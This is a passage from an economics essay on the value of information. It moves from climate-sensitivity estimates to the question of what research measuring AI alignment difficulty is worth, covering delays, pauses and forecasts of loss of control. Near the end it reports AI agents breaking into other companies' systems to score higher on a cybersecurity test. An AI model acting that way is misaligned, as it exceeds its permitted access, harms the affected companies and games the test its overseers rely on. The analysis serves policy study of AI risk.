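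A wide spread in the social cost also doesn't have to change what anyone does. The model caps abatement at 15% of emissions in 2023 and raises the cap by 15 percentage points every three years. In every 2°C and 1.5°C run, the best path follows this cap for the first few periods. A planner facing a social cost of $821 a tonne therefore abates as much at first as one facing $4,434, and learning which figure is right would change nothing until their paths separate. By 2050 the paths are far apart, so learning it before then could be valuable.

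The two levels of damage in the worked example have the same five-to-one ratio, yet raising both eightfold made perfect information worthless.

### When a lower estimate is bad news

News about sensitivity changes both people's average estimate and their confidence in it. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* (2015), examined the IPCC's 2013 decision to lower the bottom of its likely range from 2°C to 1.5°C. The change allowed for a lower sensitivity, which sounds like good news, but it also meant that scientists understood sensitivity less well than they had thought.

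They measured the effect by willingness to pay, the share of today's consumption that society would give up to prevent all future climate damage. Suppose an extra 1% of income is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one, and the share of output that survives warming T is exp(−βT²). Willingness to pay then rises with the average of T², which equals

mean² + variance

A lower estimate of climate sensitivity is bad news when the variance rises by more than the square of the mean falls. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two simple distributions. The one for the IPCC's 2007 assessment has a mean of 3.12°C and an average T² of 10.88. The one for the 2013 assessment has more weight on values below 2°C and a lower mean of 3.08°C, but its average T² is higher, at 11.00. The world should therefore pay slightly more to avoid warming, even though the expected warming is slightly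 lower.

The difference is only about 1%, and it depends on the example's assumption that the most likely value rises from 3°C to 3.25°C as the bottom of the range falls. If the most likely value stayed at 3°C, the average T² would drop to 10.13, and the news would be good. The IPCC withdrew its best estimate in 2013, so there is no official figure for deciding between the two assumptions.

They also found an exception. If the hottest outcomes tend to come with the fastest economic growth, much of the damage falls on people who are very rich. If that link and the aversion to taking from the poor to give to the rich are both strong enough, more uncertainty about warming can reduce willingness to pay.

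Research that finds warming is worse than people thought still isn't harmful, because it doesn't cause the warming and it lets people prepare. But estimates such as Hope's assume that research narrows the range of climate sensitivity, which is only guaranteed on average. The 2013 assessment widened the range, and governments that fund research have to expect this to happen sometimes.

### The same report, two readers

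Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*, applied the same reasoning to the IPCC's narrowing of its climate sensitivity range in 2021. A policymaker who simply adopts the new range should become less willing to act, because the fall in variance outweighs the small rise in the mean.

But policymakers usually have their own opinions. The 2025 version of the study considers a doubter who expects an ECS of 2°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is below 1°C. The doubter reads one of the two IPCC reports and updates by Bayes' theorem. In logarithms, the new estimate is an average of the old belief and the report's estimate, weighted towards the more precise of the two. The report gets 68% of the weight if it is the 2013 one and 92% if it is the 2021 one.

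| | Mean ECS | Standard deviation | Average T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 report at face value | 3.2°C | 2.0°C | 14.2 |
| 2021 report at face value | 3.3°C | 0.8°C | 11.5 |
| Doubter before reading | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 8.0 |
| Doubter after the 2013 report | 2.46°C | 1.2°C | 7.6 |
| Doubter after the 2021 report | 3.09°C | 0.7°C | 10.1 |

After reading the 2013 report, the doubter expects more warming than before but is slightly less willing to pay to prevent it, because the worst outcomes look less likely. After the 2021 report, the average T² is 26% higher than at the start. However precise a report is, it makes this doubter more willing to act only if its median ECS is above 2.83°C. The medians of the fitted curves are 2.71°C for 2013 and 3.21°C for 2021.

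The calculation assumes that the doubter's errors are unrelated to the IPCC's and that the doubter reads only one report. Real policymakers had eight years to absorb the 2013 assessment before the next one. But the result offers a rational explanation for an odd experimental finding that Freeman and colleagues cite. People who saw the scientific consensus became more likely to believe that humans were changing the climate, but their views on the need for policy and their willingness to donate money did not change.

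How much governments change policy in response to news about climate sensitivity, and even in which direction, depends on what they believed beforehand. The models behind the dollar estimates assume a planner who starts with the modeller's own prior.

### Policymakers who update and policymakers who don't

*Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity* (Romero-Wilcock and Wieners, 2026) tested whether it helps to keep adjusting policy to new estimates of ECS. It used the Dystopian Schumpeter-meeting-Keynes (DSK) model, in which many simulated firms follow their own rules and no planner optimises the whole economy. *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (2024) describes DSK as the first agent-based integrated assessment model. The model covers the industry of a single country and can show costs, such as unemployment, that models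 like DICE tend to miss.

The study compares policymakers who either update their policy as estimates of ECS change or keep their original approach, and who plan for either the expected ECS or the 99th percentile, a value with only a 1% chance of being too low. Romero-Wilcock and Wieners ran these four types under five mixes of policy instruments, for twenty combinations in all. They find that the choice of instruments matters much more than updating, which plays "a very limited role" unless the true ECS is very high. They conclude that this role will probably shrink further the longer climate policy remains inadequate.

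An earlier thesis, *Optimal Policy Under Uncertain Climate Sensitivity in an Agent-Based Model* (Romero-Wilcock, 2023), gives more detail on two of the policies, a carbon tax alone and a carbon tax with half of its revenue spent on renewable energy. Some policymakers update, learning from rising temperatures and from simulated progress in climate science. Only policymakers who planned for the 99th percentile were effective at meeting the Paris goals. Among these, the ones who never updated limited warming the most on average across the possible values of ECS, but also caused more unemployment.

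Ignoring new evidence produces less warming, probably because the worst case becomes less severe as knowledge improves. In the lognormal curves for the IPCC's 2013 and 2021 assessments, the 99th percentile of climate sensitivity drops from about 10.3°C to 5.6°C, although the mean hardly changes. A policymaker who planned for the worst case and updated would have relaxed climate policy a great deal.

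This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that better estimates automatically lead to better policy, but it doesn't show that the information has no value. The simulated policymakers follow fixed rules rather than choosing the best response to the news. The study also reports warming and economic effects separately, so readers must decide how much unemployment a tenth of a degree is worth before calling either approach better.

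### If governments don't re-optimise

The simplest objection to all the dollar figures is that governments respond to voters, lobbies and budgets, and do not recalculate their emissions when an estimate of ECS changes. In the election study that used the DSK model, voters punish the governing party when unemployment rises, and a change of government can undo a climate policy. Hope concedes that his estimate of ten trillion dollars requires the world to re-optimise, and Cooke and colleagues agree that "Information can have value only if it is used".

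A government doesn't have to respond perfectly for the information to be worth a lot, though. In the worked example, suppose it moves only a fraction f of the way from its existing cut of 37.5% to the best one. It then obtains this share of the full value:

1 − (1 − f)²

Adjusting policy half of the way captures 75% of the $2.5 trillion, and adjusting it a tenth of the way captures 19%, because the first adjustments correct the most expensive part of the mistake.

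Responding to the news in the wrong direction is worse than not responding at all. Suppose the government cuts only 10% of emissions and then learns that sensitivity is low. The best cut is 12.5%, so it should cut slightly more. If it stops cutting altogether because of the news, the world loses $0.6 trillion. This is a realistic worry. In 2013, researchers whose study suggested a lower sensitivity told Carbon Brief that existing policies would still not be tough enough even if estimates came down a bit.

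The same government might raise its cut to 20% on learning that sensitivity is high, which would save $3.8 trillion. If high and low sensitivity are equally likely, the news is worth $1.6 trillion on average, even though the government responds badly to learning that sensitivity is low.

Some researchers have proposed deciding in advance how policy will respond to new evidence. Otto, Frame and colleagues, in *Embracing uncertainty in climate change policy*, suggest using the regular reviews of national pledges to link emissions goals to how the climate responds. According to *Exactly how sensitive is our climate?*, Myles Allen and Dave Frame argued in 2007 that an upper limit on sensitivity matters less to policy than people assume, and that fixing carbon dioxide targets too early could be dangerous. Marangoni and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive mitigation strategies*, used a climate-economy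 model in which emissions cuts depend on observed warming. If governments adopted such a rule and kept to it, most of the objection would go away. The rule would also reduce the value of separate research into ECS, because policy would already be responding to some of the same evidence.

### Is the figure an upper bound?

One reply to the objection is to treat each estimate as an upper bound for the decision in the model, since no research programme can deliver more than perfect knowledge, perfectly used. This is correct provided that the starting policy is the best one available without the news. But nearly all the estimates consider only how much to cut emissions, and people could use the same knowledge for other decisions, so its total value could be higher.

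Adaptation is the obvious candidate. Let b be the share of the remaining damage that adaptation prevents, and c the cost of preventing all of it. The loss in the worked example becomes

L = D(1 − a)(1 − b) + 40a² + cb²

The table shows the value of learning the sensitivity now, both when people have to commit to their adaptation now and when they can wait until they would know it anyway.

| Cost of adapting fully | Must adapt now | Can adapt later |
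|---|---|---|
| No adaptation possible | $2.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| $40 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

(Full adaptation is impossible in reality. The example only tests the logic.)

Knowing climate sensitivity can be worth more than the $2.5 trillion from emissions alone. If adaptation is cheap but people have to commit to it early, the knowledge is worth $4.1 trillion, because it prevents two expensive mistakes instead of one. The best plan is to adapt fully and cut no emissions if sensitivity is high, but to adapt by only 23% if it is low. A planner who doesn't know the sensitivity has to compromise by adapting 65%.

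If adaptation can wait, the value falls sharply instead, because people who discover late that sensitivity is high can still protect themselves. Solar geoengineering had a similar effect in Harding and colleagues' results, where it reduced the value of knowing ECS by two thirds. Leaving out adaptation can therefore make an estimate either too low or too high. Farmers can change crops within a few seasons, but a sea wall or a new coastal district commits a city for many decades.

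Wielicki says better observations would improve decisions such as whether to cut emissions or adapt later, but the satellite studies put a dollar value only on the emissions cuts. Hope's model counts adaptation costs, but he re-optimises only emissions. Carlino and colleagues warn that money may shift from cutting emissions to adaptation as the effects of climate change grow. More of the value of knowing the sensitivity would then come from decisions that the published estimates leave out. A city planning a sea wall, however, needs to know how quickly the sea will rise on its own coast, which depends only partly on ECS.

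## What a dollar figure for research on alignment difficulty would need

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act reliably as its developers intend. Nobody knows how much work, time and caution that will take for systems more capable than people. This unknown, alignment difficulty, resembles climate sensitivity because knowing it would change people's decisions. For example, a company could build faster if it knew alignment was easy, but would have reason to wait if it knew alignment was hard.

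No published study seems to put a dollar value on learning the answer. The nearest ones, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, give results in percentage points of risk and in lost services. A dollar figure would need the same seven inputs that the climate estimates had:

| Input | In the climate estimates | For alignment difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A defined quantity with a scale | ECS or TCR, in degrees | Perhaps the risk that a month of safety research removes |
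| A prior | IPCC ranges and expert surveys | Forecasts of catastrophe, which mix difficulty with other things |
| A choice that depends on it | How much to cut emissions | How long to delay, or whether to stop |
| The cost of caution | Abatement costs | Benefits of AI that arrive late or never |
| The loss if caution is too small | A damage function or a temperature limit | Mostly the value of lives |
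| The accuracy and date of the signal | Instrument errors and natural variability | Unknown error rates and a short deadline |
| Someone who would act | An imaginary planner | A few competing companies and governments |

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government can delay the next stage of AI development at a cost of $1 trillion. Alignment is hard with a probability of 5%, and otherwise easy. If it is hard, the delay cuts the chance of a $1,000 trillion loss by one percentage point, which is worth $10 trillion. If it is easy, the delay does nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

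| Trillions of dollars | Hard (5%) | Easy (95%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of delay | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cost of delay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net gain | 9 | −1 | −0.5 |

Without research, the government should go ahead, since the delay costs twice its expected benefit. With perfect information, it would delay only if alignment were hard. There is a 5% chance of that, and delaying would then gain $9 trillion, so perfect information is worth $0.45 trillion.

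Now suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether alignment is hard or easy. The result is "hard" in 23% of cases, of which 4 percentage points are correct and 19 are false alarms. After a "hard" result, the probability that alignment is hard is still only 17%. But that is enough to justify the delay, because its expected benefit is then $1.74 trillion, which exceeds its cost by $0.74 trillion. Gaining $0.74 trillion 23% of the time makes the test worth $0.17 trillion.

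If the possible loss is ten times as large, the delay is worth $100 trillion when alignment is hard, or $5 trillion on average, so the government should delay if it has no test result. Perfect information would then be useful only because the government could cancel an unnecessary delay. There is a 95% chance that this would save $1 trillion, so the information is worth $0.95 trillion. The 80% test is worth nothing, because the government would delay whatever the result. Even after a report of "easy", there is a 1.3% chance that alignment is hard, which gives the delay an expected benefit of $1.3 trillion, more than the $1 trillion it costs.

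| Possible loss | Best choice without research | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 trillion | Go ahead | $0.20 trillion | 0 |
| $1,000 trillion | Go ahead | $0.45 trillion | $0.17 trillion |
| $2,000 trillion | Either | $0.95 trillion | $0.57 trillion |
| $5,000 trillion | Delay | $0.95 trillion | $0.27 trillion |
| $10,000 trillion | Delay | $0.95 trillion | 0 |

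Larger stakes therefore don't always make research more valuable. Perfect information is never worth more than $0.95 trillion here, however large the loss, and the test is worth something only if the loss is between $575 trillion and $7,700 trillion. Enormous stakes may justify the caution even without measuring the difficulty, so they aren't enough to show that we should pay a great deal to measure it.

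A more accurate test would still be useful at high stakes. If the possible loss is $10,000 trillion, a test has to be right about 84% of the time to be worth anything, and one that is right 95% of the time is worth about $0.66 trillion.

### Putting difficulty on a scale

Most descriptions of alignment difficulty are qualitative. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and in the pessimistic one AI safety is essentially unsolvable. This ranking is useful for discussion, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much a year of delay would help in each scenario, which is needed to calculate a value of information.

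Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures difficulty by the share of all later danger that a month of safety research removes. The baseline of 8.3% comes from judgments in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group considers an 18-month "takeoff period" between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. In its worked example, the chance of losing control of AI over this period is 75% at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

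Gan works backwards from the two percentages:

1. Convert each probability P into a cumulative hazard, H = −ln(1 − P). The 75% becomes 1.386 and the 40% becomes 0.511.
2. Represent the stricter regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5% of computing power.
3. Subtract the small hazard of operating existing models during the pause, 0.018. That leaves 0.493 for the rest of the period.
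4. The year of research must therefore cut the later hazard to 0.493/1.386, or about 36% of its original level. Removing 8.3% of what remains each month does this.

The 8.3% is a restatement of two opinions, and treating the regime as a pause is another assumption. Gan says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. But the scale has the right form for a value-of-information calculation, because it connects the unknown directly to what a delay would achieve.

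It also shows that whether a hard problem justifies delay depends on what "hard" means. In the invented example, a hard problem makes delay worthwhile. But in Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse, because the world spends longer operating dangerous systems. One of the proposed rules reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

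A modest delay is thus most useful when alignment is neither easy nor hopeless. If it is easy, nobody needs the delay, and if it is hopeless, only stopping would help. We can still place alignment difficulty on a single scale from easy to hard, but the best length of delay needn't rise steadily along it. In the climate models, more warming always calls for at least as much abatement, so climate economists never had this problem.

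### Forecasts of catastrophe are not a prior

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe differ widely. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75%, Gan lists the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. The figures cover different periods and events, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

None of them is a distribution for alignment difficulty. Suppose two people both answer a survey by putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard enough to make catastrophe certain and a 90% chance that there is no danger. The other is sure that the problem is moderately hard and that developers have a 90% chance of solving it. The first could learn something very valuable from research that measures the difficulty, but the second would learn nothing from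 it because they already claim to know the difficulty.

People who disagree about the prior will also disagree about what research is worth. In the invented example with a $1,000 trillion loss, someone who thinks alignment has a 25% chance of being hard would value perfect information at $0.75 trillion. Someone who puts the chance at 75% would value it at $0.25 trillion, and would find the 80% test worthless because they would delay whatever the result.

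Climate economists could take a range for climate sensitivity from the IPCC, but alignment difficulty has no comparable agreed range. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts because they disagreed about the risk from AI over the next century. For now, an estimate would have to give a separate value for each of several priors about alignment difficulty.

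### Which decisions could change

The simplest decision that could depend on alignment difficulty is whether to develop advanced AI at all. In slides from November 2025, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers AI that would raise growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how much people gain from extra income, standard economic analysis implies that people would accept a risk of up to 33%. If people gain less from becoming very rich, the cutoff falls to 2% or lower. If AI would also halve death rates, that lower cutoff rises to about 25%.

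*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a much lower cutoff, 0.28%, for an immediate one-off risk, with growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate. Research on alignment can change the decision only by moving the estimated risk across the cutoff. Someone who estimates the risk at 10% would build under a cutoff of 33% but not under one of 0.28%, and only quite a surprising result would reverse either decision. The cutoffs differ by a factor of more than a hundred because of questions about preferences and economic growth that alignment research can't settle.

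A more promising decision is how long to slow AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years.

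This is largely a disagreement about alignment difficulty. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads its closest rival by four to eight months, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. If alignment takes an extra year, the United States might be able to delay that long on its own. If it takes ten years, only an agreement that includes China would give enough time. Good evidence either way could therefore change which policy a government pursues.

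Some people have already decided what the first step should be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the uncertainty as a reason to prepare for a long pause, and adds that a halt would also have to deal with other problems of unknown difficulty. The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. For them, information this year would be worth little, just as the 80% test was worth nothing to a government that would delay anyway. Such information would become valuable later, when they had to decide whether to end the pause.

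### What six weeks of caution buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. According to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make it up. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

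Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a version of the same model for superintelligence, a later milestone. Here are the modelled effects if companies kept to each rule throughout the takeoff period:

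| Rule | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later for 60–90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later for 60–90 days | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The 60-day rule adds about a third of a year, much less than Amodei's extra year or two.

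An announced delay of six weeks therefore delays dangerous capabilities by only about 6% of that time. If the safety benefit in the invented example shrank in the same proportion, from $10 trillion to $0.6 trillion, the delay would never be worth its $1 trillion cost, so measuring the difficulty would be worth nothing. If the cost also shrank in that proportion, perfect information would still be worth $27 billion, down from $450 billion.

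But the delay may matter mainly because it gives Anthropic's staff six weeks to improve alignment methods before they train this model. That work could make the model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Nobody has estimated how much safer, so we can't say what the delay achieves if alignment is hard.

The cost of caution is just as uncertain. Gan counts the services that customers lose while companies use their computers for safety research or release better models late. Deaths that earlier AI would have prevented should count too. About three million Americans die each year. If AI would eventually halve death rates, a year's delay could lead to 1.5 million additional American deaths, or a loss of $15 trillion at the $10 million per life that US agencies typically use. That figure is much too high, since most people who die are old and the $10 million represents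 about 40 remaining years of life. Even a fifth of it, $3 trillion, would be three times the invented $1 trillion.

### The size of the loss

The value of lives also gives a rough scale for the loss. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and counting the rest of the world would multiply that figure. Both losses in the invented example, $1,000 trillion and $10,000 trillion, are therefore defensible, but the 80% test is worth $170 billion with one and nothing with the other.

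Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of life to ask how much people should pay for safety. The comparison is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk from AI, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

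Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right side is 1.8%. The baseline of a fuller version of the model assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's entire output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Across many random draws of the inputs, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of output. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% is justified in most cases, even without counting future generations.

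These results look too high. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years adds up to 1.58 times a year's output, but Jones values the removable part of the risk at only about 0.6 times a year's output. People in the model would therefore pay more than twice what complete success is worth to them. The equations in the March 2025 version seem to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

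Charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The simple formula then gives 0.18% instead of 1.8%. In the baseline, the first dollar spent buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's results for risks of 0.5% and 1% (8.3% and 15.8% of output) now apply to risks of 5% and 10%. Those are the medians in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, so heavy spending is still justified for anyone who believes the survey. At a 1% risk, the argument now needs something else, such as concern for future generations.

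*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk, and calls the present underinvestment in safety "colossal". But the 10% figure assumes that the spending removes the risk for certain. The value of research depends on how likely it is to succeed, and both studies have to make an assumption about that likelihood.

### A signal that is accurate and early enough

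Engineers can list a satellite's sources of error and calculate how long it will take to detect a trend. Researchers have no comparable formula for a test of alignment difficulty, because they can only test existing models and the question is about stronger ones. A method that works on every model today might fail on the next, and a test's error rate on stronger models can't be known until those models exist.

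Forecasters have begun to score how informative different questions would be. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and obtained 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views about the risk from AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, given each possible answer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the new questions with answers due in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

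The institute calls this score the "value of information", but it measures how far an answer would move a forecast and doesn't account for costs or decisions. In the invented example, the 80% test moves the probability that alignment is hard from 5% to either 17% or 1.3%. These shifts are the same whether the loss is $1,000 trillion or $10,000 trillion, but the test is worth $170 billion in the first case and nothing in the second. The scores are still useful for choosing what to measure, since a question whose answer wouldn't move a forecast is unlikely to change a decision.

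The timing of an answer matters much more for alignment than for the climate. Hope found that learning TCR ten years later reduced the value of that knowledge by only 6%. Gan's takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A month's pause at the beginning prevents far more hazard than it adds. By month 16, a pause with ordinary safety research does more harm than good, because the existing models are already dangerous and little of the later hazard remains to prevent. Learning then that alignment is hard would be nearly useless, at least for deciding whether to pause.

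### The nearest things to an estimate

Gan comes closest to pricing a better measurement. A regulator wants to promise that the hazard from all companies together will not exceed about 4.9% a month, and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety research, the hazard at the end of the takeoff period would be 57 times that limit, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the baseline research productivity, for a total of about 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If research productivity is below 57% of the baseline (17.2/30), no rule can keep both promises.

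What the regulator can promise, and at what price, depends on how low a productivity the evidence rules out:

| Lowest productivity still possible (share of baseline) | Can the regulator promise both? | Cheapest known cost, share of five-year services |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

Evidence that raised the lower limit from 69% to 100% would save customers nearly 9% of five years of AI services. Multiplying that share by the dollar value of those services would give a dollar value for measuring alignment difficulty, or at least for ruling out the worst cases.

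However, part of the saving comes from accepting more risk. If productivity is actually at the baseline, the expensive policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe and the cheap one leaves 8%. With a $1,000 trillion loss, those six percentage points add $60 trillion in expected losses. The regulator in the model cares only about keeping the promises, so the cost of keeping them falls even though people may be worse off.

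*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. In its model, a regulator fixes the division of computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research before anyone knows which of 13 possible descriptions of safety research is true. Gan measures regret, the extra chance of catastrophe compared with choosing after the truth is known. At the main budget, the worst regret is 5.90 percentage points, assuming customers can use the computing power that becomes free at the end of the takeoff period.

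Knowing whether safety research is unproductive would leave the worst regret at 5.90 points, while knowing whether it also speeds up capabilities would cut that regret to zero. If it does, the same safety work delays AI less and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could justify more of it.

The two results are consistent because the regulators can change different things. In the companion paper, the regulator has a fixed budget for the services that customers may lose, and uses it for safety whether or not the research is productive. Across the ten descriptions in which safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the fixed rule is within 0.15 points of the best informed rule. Productivity would presumably matter a lot more if the regulator could also change the size of the budget. Gan notes that the exercise leaves out noisy signals and the cost of obtaining them, so it doesn't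 estimate the value of measuring productivity in general.

Jones's model can give a rough dollar figure if we assume that spending one year's output would remove either 10% or 90% of the removable risk, with equal probability. These two values are invented, but both lie within the range Jones considers. We also assume a 5% risk, half of it removable, and count the cost of all ten years of spending. If people don't know which value is right, they should spend 5.6% of output a year. If they knew, they would spend 7.8% if it were 90% and nothing if it were 10%.

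In the model, knowing how hard alignment is would be worth about a quarter of a year's consumption, or $14,000 for each American and nearly $5 trillion for the country. About five sixths of this comes from not wasting money on research that would fail. Spending less on a deadly problem because it is nearly unsolvable seems odd, but people in the model can choose only how much to spend, and AI development goes ahead regardless. If they could also delay or stop it, learning that spending works badly could be worth far more.

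### Who would act on the news

For AI, new evidence would probably go to a few companies and the governments that might regulate them. Amodei comes close to stating a rule that depends on alignment difficulty, writing that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would be enough. The rule also covers only the extreme case, because he otherwise considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

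Companies have slowed down for other reasons. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, though Anthropic says no incident prompted its own six-week delay. A research result about the difficulty of aligning future systems would be easier to doubt than a break-in, so it might need much stronger evidence to get the same response.

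Competition weakens the link further. A company that learns alignment is hard bears the cost of slowing down, while its rivals share the benefit or overtake it. If they overtake it, its delay may not reduce the risk at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Rules agreed in advance would also make research more valuable, because everyone would know which result triggers which delay.

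### Measuring the difficulty and reducing it

Better satellites improve estimates of climate sensitivity without changing the sensitivity itself. Alignment research can both show how difficult alignment is and make it less difficult, since a project that tests whether a method works on stronger models may also improve the method. A dollar figure would need to value these two benefits separately.

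Suppose, in the invented example, that new research produces a technique that cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point if alignment is hard, with or without a delay. With a loss of $1,000 trillion, that cut is worth $10 trillion if alignment is hard, and the chance that it is hard is 5%, so the technique is worth $0.5 trillion. If the loss is ten times as large, the technique is worth $5 trillion, while the value of perfect information rises only from $0.45 trillion to $0.95 trillion and the value of the 80% test falls to zero. The argument that enormous stakes justify enormous spending is therefore much stronger for research that makes AI safer than for research that measures how hard alignment is. Developers have to adopt the technique for it to have this value, but nobody has to change a decision about when to build.

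Progress on alignment methods also changes the value of research on alignment difficulty. Suppose a new method makes delay half as useful when alignment is hard, because developers can now do much of the work without extra time. With a $1,000 trillion loss, the value of perfect information drops from $0.45 trillion to $0.20 trillion. With a $10,000 trillion loss, the value of the 80% test rises from zero to $0.27 trillion, because the government would now go ahead if the test reported "easy".

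Jones's figures and those in *The Economics of p(doom)* are about reducing the risk, so they can't be used as the value of measuring alignment difficulty. Gan's productivity scale links risk reduction to alignment difficulty because it describes how much danger each month of safety research removes. If that amount were known, a funder could use it to decide how much research to pay for, and a regulator could use it to decide how long to wait for the research.
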